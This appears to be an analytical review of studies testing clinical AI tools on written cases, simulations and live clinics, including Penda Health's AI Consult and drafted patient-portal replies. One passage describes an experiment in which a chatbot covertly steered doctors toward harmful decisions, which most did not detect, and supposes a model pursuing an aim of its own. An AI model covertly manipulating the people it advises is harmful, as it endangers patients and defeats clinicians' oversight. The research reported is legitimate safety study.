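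A simple formula separates what these experiments measure from what they leave out:

extra mistakes = share of advice that is wrong × (error rate with wrong advice − error rate without advice)

In the 2025 Michigan study, wrong advice raised doctors' error rate by 12 percentage points. With that increase, a tool that gave wrong advice in 2% of decisions would cause about 2.4 extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions, and one that was wrong in 25% would cause 30. A vignette study cannot show how often a tool will give wrong advice, because that depends on the tool and the hospital's patients. It also cannot show how many of the mistakes would injure someone, since a colleague or a later test might correct them. The 12-point increase may also change if the tool's errors are so rare that doctors stop looking for them.

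Experiments need cases without advice to show how often doctors would make the same mistakes on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation, but doctors saw them in only about half. When the main suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, they still matched in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the agreement that looks like over-reliance would therefore have occurred anyway, because the same cases lead doctors and software to the same wrong diagnoses. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is a good one, although one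 of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant, which had an interest in a reassuring result.

Researchers have several replies to the objection that the errors in their test advice are unrealistic. Gaube and colleagues gave fewer wrong suggestions than right ones because any tool a hospital adopted would be right more often than not. They also asked six more radiologists to check that the wrong advice was plausible. This check helps rule out absurd errors, but two wrong suggestions in eight is still a high rate. They answer the concern that people take less care online by noting that some participants got every case right, including those with wrong advice. This shows that the task was possible, but it is little evidence of how hard the average participant tried.

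Jabbour and colleagues put predictions that were mostly wrong in half of their AI-assisted cases so that they could detect an effect. Participants took about 20 minutes to complete nine cases. If only one AI-assisted case in 20 had contained such a prediction, each clinician would have needed about 60 AI-assisted cases, or more than two hours, to see three of them. The mix was also less artificial than it may seem, since 23 of the 45 patients had at least one of these predictions. The researchers accept that clinicians might feel more pressure to be accurate in real care and rely on AI differently, and they call for a study in that setting. Because such a study carries risks for patients, they regard vignettes as an important first step for finding possible harms.

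Vinas and colleagues defend artificial cases because such cases exclude every influence on a decision except the AI's label. With a real disease, doctors' prior knowledge would also have affected their decisions, making the label's effect hard to separate. The researchers advise caution in applying the results to practice. That caution is appropriate because the doctors knew nothing about a patient except the AI's one-word label.

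These replies justify using seeded errors to test whether clinicians can be misled and which kinds of advice mislead them most. To estimate the harm in practice, a hospital could adapt the Spanish design for live use, once earlier tests had shown the tool to be reasonably safe. The hospital would show doctors the AI's advice for a random half of patients, record it without showing it for the rest, and later compare doctors' decisions between the two groups in cases where the advice was wrong. Nobody would knowingly give a doctor bad advice, and the errors would occur as often and be as believable as they are in normal use.

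## Doctors consulting chatbots, on written cases and in clinics

The software in the Michigan experiments showed its rating without being asked, but a chatbot gives advice only after a doctor types a question, and the advice depends on how the question is worded. The doctor can then challenge the answer and may find the reply persuasive. Researchers who test chatbots therefore have to study what doctors ask and which answers they believe. In a real clinic, they also have to find out whether doctors use the chatbot at all.

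### Diagnosis with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known trial on written cases, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the model it tested is so old. The trial randomised 50 US doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, into two groups. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, then among the strongest models, along with their usual sources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. The other could use anything except a language model.

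Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases and typically finished five. The cases described real patients. Researchers had used them decades earlier to test diagnostic software but had never published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two points for each of the other parts. The right final diagnosis earned only two points, so the score mostly reflects how well doctors set out their reasoning.

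Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. The published percentages are all consistent with a maximum of 19 points per case, which would make the medians about 14.5 points for doctors with GPT-4, 14 for those without it and 17.5 for GPT-4 alone.

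As Sánchez points out, the confidence interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The results for the final diagnosis are compatible with a larger benefit. The odds of a diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.0. Fifty doctors were too few to determine whether GPT-4 improves the final diagnosis, which matters most to a patient.

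### Why a strong chatbot helped so little

The researchers had usable transcripts for 22 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had used the chatbot.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors asked poor questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case and all the questions in a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The doctors had no training and little practice, and 29 of the 50 used chatbots less than once a month. These 29 gained nothing from GPT-4. Doctors who used chatbots more often scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from −7 to 16.

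Sánchez lists two more possible reasons: doctors may have stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations. The transcripts might show whether a doctor never got the right diagnosis from GPT-4 or got it and rejected it, and these two problems call for different help.

The scoring may also have widened the gap between GPT-4 and the doctors. GPT-4 can write out every finding for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may know the answer and still leave out half of those findings. Clinicians had also already collected and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of a doctor's job. Goh and colleagues give this as one reason not to take the 92% as support for letting a chatbot diagnose patients without a doctor.

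The gap led to a follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, in which researchers gave GPT-4 standing instructions for working through a diagnosis with a doctor. Cusacovich and colleagues, reviewing this later work, write that benefits may be larger when doctors have training in AI or when the software structures the collaboration. If so, the 2-point difference is a better measure of what happens when doctors are given an unfamiliar chat window than of what they could do with GPT-4.

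### Treatment decisions with GPT-4

The Stanford group's trial of treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), found a clearer benefit. The researchers randomised 92 doctors into two groups of 46 and gave them an hour for five cases. Information arrived in stages, as it does in a hospital, and doctors had to say what they would do next.

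Such questions often have no single right answer. The paper gives the example of a 2 cm lump that a scan finds by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy might be best for someone who is unlikely to return for an appointment, while repeated scans might be best for someone who does not have long to live.

Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the doctors who used it did about as well as the model. However, that comparison includes only 25 answers from GPT-4, and the true difference could be several points in either direction.

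The marking scheme probably exaggerates the benefit. Graders gave credit for answers on a list agreed by experts but took nothing off for wrong ones. Adding to an answer could therefore only raise its score, and chatbots tend to write long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, the difference fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may go too far, since a more complete plan takes more words.

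Graders separately rated how likely the answers were to cause harm and found no clear difference between the groups. They rated 4.2% of the answers from doctors with GPT-4 as highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% of those from doctors without it. For answers moderately likely to cause harm, the figures were 8.5% and 11.4%.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the two trials' results may differ because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or how doctors used the chatbot. Another likely reason is that doctors had more room to improve on treatment, where they scored 36% without GPT-4, than on diagnosis, where they scored 74%.

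Doctors with GPT-4 scored better on the treatment cases but also spent about two minutes longer on each one. In the diagnosis trial, they were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Certified software that saved time

In a trial reported in September 2026, certified diagnostic software made doctors faster but no more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) identifies the study as the ALLIANCE trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 82 doctors from seven hospitals in two countries to work on difficult rheumatology cases with either the software, a language-model system called Prof. Valmed, or ordinary search tools.

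The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary tools. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds without it.

The doctors almost certainly diagnosed prepared cases, not their own patients. Each doctor gave a diagnosis, consulted a tool and gave a second diagnosis within minutes, and the researchers could mark both against a known answer. In a rheumatology clinic, a diagnosis may take weeks of tests. Yesil Science presents the result as a failure in "real clinical workflows", but the study's design does not support that claim.

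The trial also cannot show how much either tool helped. Both groups improved by about 11 or 12 points, but some of that may have come from thinking about the case a second time, and apparently no group answered twice without help. The time saving is easier to interpret. If the software is as accurate as a search engine, saving two minutes on a hard case is a real benefit, though a small one for a doctor who looks something up only a few times a day.

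### Flawed advice and deliberate manipulation

Unlike the researchers in these three trials, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tampered with a chatbot's advice. In their randomised trial, doctors trained in AI received some flawed advice.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in deliberately manipulating doctors through a chatbot. The researchers recruited 225 doctors from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other serious neurological conditions. The doctors made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the chatbot's help. They did not know that the researchers had set it to steer them towards correct options in one part of the experiment and harmful options in the other. A panel of experts had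 agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Helpful setting | Harmful setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Doctors who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 doctors who made harmful decisions under the harmful setting, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two doctors reported suspecting that it was systematically steering them.

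Barrit and colleagues found no clear sign that more experienced doctors were better protected, but some doctors do seem to have been harder to mislead than others. Each doctor made about 11 of the 2,485 targeted decisions on average, or five or six in each setting if the split was even. If every doctor had a 49% chance of choosing the harmful option in each of five or six decisions, only about 6 of the 225 would have avoided it every time, but 35 did.

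The 49% does not measure how often chatbots mislead doctors in ordinary use, because this model kept working towards the same harmful option. A chatbot that invents a drug interaction by mistake will often contradict itself in its next answer. The 2% is probably lower than the rate at which these doctors would have made harmful decisions alone, because the comparison chatbot was steering them towards the right answer. The experiment does show what could happen if someone tampered with a hospital's chatbot, or if a model pursued an aim of its own. In either case, a rule that the doctor always makes the final decision would offer little protection.

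Doctors were much harder to mislead in the mock intensive care ward, where they stopped 83% of dangerous sepsis doses. Those doses were extreme, and the AI made a single recommendation each time and could not respond to a doctor's doubts. The doctors had also chosen their own dose first. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

Other evidence on experience is more reassuring. In an experiment described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced primary care doctors kept their diagnostic accuracy even when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more often. According to the article, experts can check an argument against what they already know.

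In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, chatbot suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Less experienced doctors may therefore have the most to gain from a chatbot and also be the least able to catch its mistakes.

Doctors do not seem to discount advice because it comes from an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty received the kind of advice a specialist gives when a doctor asks about a patient. They rated AI-written advice as highly as a specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed it came from. Gaube and colleagues had found the same with X-rays. Equal trust is reasonable only if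 the advice is equally good, and adoption rates do not measure its quality.

### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when Penda gave half of these clinicians a tool called AI Consult.

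AI Consult automatically sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o each time they finish a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but they can still keep their original decision.

Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic got AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits from late January to mid-April 2025, and 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without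 it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% with it and 35% without it.

The first month went much less well. Penda ran the tool silently for the other clinicians, recording the alerts without showing them, so the researchers could compare how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians who had the tool were clicking past its warnings or not seeing them in time.

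| | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer diagnostic errors with the tool | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Fewer treatment errors with the tool | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |
| Visits ending in red, with the tool | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits ending in red, without it | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |

Penda responded with what it calls active deployment. Managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. Engineers also fixed a fault that had not appeared in testing, in which the tool's answers arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians used it at once.

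Because coaching and repairs overlapped, the study cannot separate their effects. The improvement in error rates between the two periods could also be partly chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The fall in unresolved alerts is much clearer. The clinicians without AI Consult did not get the coaching that came with it, so the 13% measures the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. A hospital that only installs the software would probably see results closer to those of the first month.

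The raters also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. A clinician can also turn a red alert green by editing the record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger check at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which were written before the feedback and which after. Laboratory tests provided a further comparison.

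OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the Penda study and took part in the analysis.

### The same tool in a randomised trial of patient outcomes

In follow-up calls during the first Penda study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

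A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, according to the medical news service epocrates. Reviewers who did not know which group each case came from again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 severe alerts safe and appropriate. ReachMD, another medical news service, reports that antibiotic-related costs were lower in the AI group.

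Better decisions may have helped patients without the trial detecting it. With two equal groups and a failure rate of about 2%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more, and would be somewhat wider after allowing for differences between clinicians. The trial could therefore have missed a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, which would matter across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician prescribes. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study and kept habits they learned from it, which would shrink the difference further.

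An average over two weeks also gives little information about rare but serious conditions. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child whom a clinician named Njeri referred to a specialist after using AI Consult. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Njeri said that on any other day the child would have gone home. One case cannot show how often this happens. To find out, a trial would need many more patients or a longer follow-up.

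### An emergency department where use fell

Penda built its tool to run automatically because few clinicians had made full use of an earlier version, which ran only when they pressed a button. Clinicians used that version in about 60% of visits. A hospital in Israel had the same problem with SHAKED, a system built on several language models.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED in a large emergency department for four weeks. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, the study covered 1,138 patients in two units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients.

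Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with SHAKED, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). According to the American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, the developers had claimed that SHAKED cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes.

Over the four weeks, use fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each hour of a shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 39% chance after four hours and 14% after eight.

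Yesil blames the overall decline on tiredness. Tiredness may explain the pattern within a shift, although late hours may also be busier or bring different patients. It does not explain the decline from week to week, because doctors start each shift afresh. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that they seldom learned anything new from the advice, so that even appropriate advice wasn't worth the time it took to open.

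Low use also makes the result for length of stay hard to interpret. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes whenever doctors opened it and they opened it for half their patients, the average saving would be 10 minutes, which a study of this size could easily miss.

### What the comparison can bear

No tool in these studies went through both a written-case trial and a live one, so nobody can calculate how well written-case results predicted live ones. The Stanford trials gave US doctors a chat window and scored their written reasoning. Penda gave Kenyan clinical officers automatic alerts and counted errors in their notes. The 6.5-point gain at Stanford and the 13% fall in errors at Penda measure different things, so although they seem broadly consistent, the similarity may be a coincidence.

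The more useful comparison concerns what the written-case trials took for granted. In the diagnosis trial, every doctor with a surviving transcript used the chatbot. They had an hour set aside, payment for taking part and little else to do. In the emergency department, most doctors had stopped opening the tool within a month. A rough way to adjust a written-case result is:

effect in practice = share of cases in which doctors use the tool × effect when they use it

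If doctors used GPT-4 for only 30% of their treatment decisions, the 6.5-point gain would shrink to about 2 points, and a trial would need about 11 times as many participants to detect it. The loss might be smaller, because doctors do not choose cases at random. The odds that they opened SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations as for others. If doctors save a tool for the cases where it helps most, they could get much more than 30% of the benefit by using it 30% of the time.

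Even when clinicians use an AI tool, care may not improve. In the first month at Penda, clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert, yet they left about as many problems unresolved as colleagues who saw no alerts. Some had already told the patient the plan and found it awkward to change it. Others wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so the advice came too late. Written cases could not have revealed either problem because they involve no real patient.

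Live studies can also miss harm. Penda's staff reported no case in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm, but staff can report wrong advice only if they notice it. In the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, about three-quarters of the doctors who made harmful decisions under the harmful setting reported nothing unusual. The expert review of 1,000 severe alerts in the later Penda trial is better evidence of safety, because it did not rely on the clinicians who had received the advice.

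## AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated inbox

AI can draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to check, whereas at Penda Health the clinicians wrote the notes and the AI commented on them. The drafting tool is a response to overfull inboxes. Many patients can write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website or app connected to their medical record. The number of patient messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026).

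When a patient sends a message, software passes it to a language model along with parts of the patient's record, such as the last visit note. The model drafts a reply, which the clinician can edit and send, or ignore. Health systems that have tried such drafts with real patients have mostly used the record system made by Epic, a US software company, often with GPT-4. No draft reaches the patient until a clinician sends it, so the clinician's review is the main protection against a wrong answer.

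### Twenty doctors, 18 drafts and four errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested that protection in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, with 20 practising primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor worked through a mock inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, which they edited before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors that the researchers had planted. Biro and Ratwani explain in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that their employer, MedStar Health, wanted to understand the risks before introducing such drafts itself.

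One faulty draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, the emergency that the Italian specialists treated in their simulation.

The 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two-thirds of the four errors on average, so a typical doctor caught one or two. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Only one doctor caught all four, and that may have been luck. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 would catch them all.

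Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors, or seven to nine per draft, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 13 doctors missed each error, so at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in. Doctors may therefore edit a draft without checking its advice.

Only five doctors corrected the reply about the child. The mistake is easy to make because both illnesses can cause vomiting and stomach pain. But a stomach virus usually passes without treatment, while untreated ketoacidosis can lead to coma or death. A parent who received the draft might have kept the child at home.

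Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers could highlight critical parts of a draft, such as drug names, to remind doctors to verify them. This might have helped doctors notice the misspelt drug name, but it would not have helped in the child's case, because software cannot highlight a diagnosis that the draft leaves out.

Afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Only 70% agreed that they were accurate, so at least four of the 20 doctors called the drafts trustworthy without calling them accurate. Perhaps those doctors meant that the drafts were good enough to start from.

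The experiment had no group of doctors writing replies without AI, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the drafts caused. A doctor writing alone would be unlikely to misspell the same drug, but might also have suspected a stomach virus or not known that the vaccine guidance had changed. The two-thirds figure is therefore not comparable with the 11-point loss in the Michigan experiment, which subtracted the mistakes clinicians made unaided. The experiment also has the usual limits of seeded errors, since four faulty drafts in 18 is a high rate.

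*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) included a condition without drafts. Nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft, or telling the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers saw automation bias when a draft was inaccurate. Giving the model instructions took less effort than editing directly but introduced new errors.

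### Most drafts go unused at work

Biro and colleagues asked their participants to review and edit the drafts, but clinicians at work can ignore drafts and usually do. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that 162 clinicians in a Stanford pilot used 20% of drafts on average. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a nearly identical rate, 19.4%, among 75 staff at a New York health system. Use there rose from 12% to 20% after the researchers improved the instructions to the model.

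*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined a later sample of 1,570 drafts from Stanford, dated October 2024 to January 2025. Clinicians had used 132 of them, or 8%, an even lower share than in the pilot. The later sample covered 11 specialties and the pilot only two, so the figures do not prove that use fell.

The highest figure comes from *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), which reports that doctors at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, used the draft for 58% of replies. But the 100 doctors sent only 919 messages in 16 weeks, or about nine each, so many were probably still trying the tool out. The Dutch and New York percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of replies and the second is a share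 of the drafts that staff saw.

### Time and editing in live use

The largest live study, from Columbia University's medical centre, covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that patients' average wait for an answer rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced drafts in December 2024. But when clinicians used a draft, the wait was 29.5% shorter.

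Neither number measures how a draft affects a doctor's working time, because a message may wait for hours before anyone opens it. Clinicians may also choose drafts for simple questions that they would have answered quickly anyway. Something other than the tool could also have slowed replies after December 2024.

Studies that timed clinicians at the screen found that drafts saved little or no time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the median response in New York took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. Staff used about one draft in five, so the 24-second saving would disappear if they spent more than about six seconds looking at each draft they rejected. The Dutch doctors took 153 seconds with a draft and 157 with a blank reply, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated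 Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports that 122 physicians at UC San Diego spent more time reading messages and no less time replying, and that their replies were longer.

Clinicians in the Stanford pilot nevertheless reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In the mock inbox, 80% of doctors had also said that the drafts reduced their mental work. The simulation seems to have predicted fairly well how doctors would feel about the tool.

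The mock inbox probably did less well at predicting how much clinicians would edit the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one health system where clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both are shares of all drafts, about one used draft in seven was sent with little or no editing. In the mock inbox, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts untouched. In Groningen, 43% of the replies that began with a draft kept a large part of its text, so editing varies considerably between sites.

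Much of the editing has little to do with safety. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which corrections to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling changes took more time in total because they were so frequent. Heavy editing in a log may therefore be mostly doctors correcting appointment details.

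### What low use does to a forecast of harm

A mock inbox could be used to predict two different things: how often clinicians use a draft, and how often they catch an error in a draft they use. *npj Digital Medicine*'s 20 doctors provide evidence only on the second, because using the drafts was part of their task. A forecast of harm needs both, along with the share of used drafts that contain an error:

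faulty replies = drafts × share used × error rate in used drafts × share of errors missed

The error rate is the least certain part. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models should do better, so suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error.

| Assumptions | Faulty replies per 1,000 drafts |
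|---|---|
| Doctors use every draft and miss two-thirds of errors | 33 |
| Doctors use one draft in five and miss two-thirds of errors | 7 |
| The same, but errors are less common in used drafts, as at Stanford | 3 |
| Doctors use one draft in five and miss every error | 10 |

The third row reflects that clinicians do not pick drafts at random. In the Stanford sample, an automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Used drafts therefore had about 42% of the average error rate. Clinicians tended to discard drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer.

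The fourth row also allows for the possibility that busy doctors who notice an error discard the draft instead of correcting it. The errors in the drafts they do use may then be mostly ones they have not noticed, and the share missed among used drafts could be higher than two-thirds, even if doctors at work are as careful as those in the simulation. Chen and colleagues found that some subtle errors were slightly more common in used drafts. One was failing to send a patient for urgent care, the same kind of error as in the reply about the child. The difference for that error was 1.1 percentage points, or only one or two drafts out of 132, so it may be chance.

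On these assumptions, a forecast in which clinicians used every draft would overstate the harm by a factor of 3 to 12. But low use won't protect patients indefinitely, because clinicians will probably use more drafts as the drafts improve, and there are signs of improvement. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared replies to 51 messages. They rated the replies from two models the hospital ran itself above Epic's drafts, and thought they would need less editing. If use rose from 20% to 60%, the error rate in used drafts would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the number of faulty replies the same.

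The share of errors missed could differ at work for other reasons. A doctor who knows the child's family might have read the message about vomiting with more suspicion, and a worried parent might write again or telephone. But doctors might miss more errors when they answer messages at home after a day in clinic, which participants in a simulation do not usually do. At Columbia, when a patient wrote outside working hours, clinicians were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reply after hours if they used a draft, but nobody measured whether those replies were less accurate.

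### Finding the errors that clinicians send

Health systems can use their own logs to measure how often clinicians start from the AI draft and how much of the text they change. The logs don't show whether the final advice was right. To measure how many errors clinicians catch, someone has to read the patient's message, the relevant parts of the medical record, the draft and the reply that was sent.

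The Stanford researchers had most of this material in an archive of 146,681 patient messages, each with the AI's draft and the clinician's final reply. But they counted errors only in the drafts, so their results do not show how many errors clinicians removed before sending. No health system appears to have published an audit that shows this.

Such an audit would take a lot of work. If 2% of used drafts contained a serious error, doctors would have to read about 5,000 drafts to find 100 errors, which would be enough to measure the share of them that clinicians missed to within about nine percentage points. The doctors would also need to read replies that clinicians wrote without a draft, to find out how often clinicians make the same mistakes on their own.

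An automated checker could reduce the amount of reading by picking out suspicious drafts, but it would introduce a bias. A physician reviewed 100 of the Stanford drafts and marked 102 errors. The better version of the checker found 59 of these and flagged 75 more that the physician had not marked. If the checker tends to miss the same omissions as busy clinicians, an audit that relied on it would overestimate how well clinicians catch errors.

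## Google's AMIE: from patient actors to a primary care clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental chatbot from Google, exchanges messages with patients directly, unlike AI that drafts replies for a clinician to read first. It asks patients about their symptoms and then gives them a list of possible diagnoses. Google's researchers first tested it on patient actors and then, in 2025, on patients at a clinic in Boston. The clinic results can be used to check how well the results with actors held up in live use.

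### An examination for trainees, adapted for a chatbot

The tests with actors follow the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which examiners grade a trainee's consultation with a patient actor against a fixed list of criteria. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, these exams are now a common part of licensing doctors around the world.

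In Google's version, each actor goes through the same scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a primary care doctor, in random order. The researchers do not tell the actor which is which. After each chat, the actor rates the conversation, and AMIE or the doctor fills in a questionnaire with a ranked list of up to ten diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. Three specialists then separately rate the transcript and the questionnaire, also without being told who produced them, and the researchers use the middle rating or the majority view.

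Unlike in most of the experiments described so far, AMIE and the doctor work separately on the same case. So the results show which of them did better, but not whether a doctor would follow AMIE's bad advice.

### The first study with actors

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios written in Canada, the United Kingdom and India. AMIE's diagnoses were significantly more accurate, whether the researchers counted only the top diagnosis or the whole list. AMIE listed ten diagnoses and the doctors listed 5.4 on average, which helped AMIE when the whole list counted but cannot explain its lead on the top diagnosis.

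Specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 measures, and actors did so on 25 of 26. These totals make the advantage look broader than it was, because most of the measures concern empathy and communication and so overlap heavily. Specialists found no significant difference on two measures that are important for safety: whether the advice to seek more urgent or specialist care was appropriate, and whether the answers were free of invented information.

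The scenarios also differed from ordinary primary care, where much of a doctor's work is ruling out disease. Only ten of the 159 were designed mainly around patients with no new worrying diagnosis, so a tendency to suggest too many illnesses would lower a chatbot's score only slightly.

### How text chat may have handicapped the doctors

Doctors normally consult in person, by telephone or by video. When they write to patients, it is usually about things like repeat prescriptions, which don't need an answer within seconds. The doctors in the study had two practice sessions with the chat window, while Google had trained AMIE on thousands of written consultations, many of them generated by software that simulated both doctor and patient.

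AMIE's replies were also longer and better organised. Tu and colleagues suggest that this could have made AMIE seem more caring, since patients tend to be more satisfied when a doctor spends more time with them. Doctors in a timed chat have to type any concern they want to show, whereas in a consulting room they can also slow down or look up from the screen.

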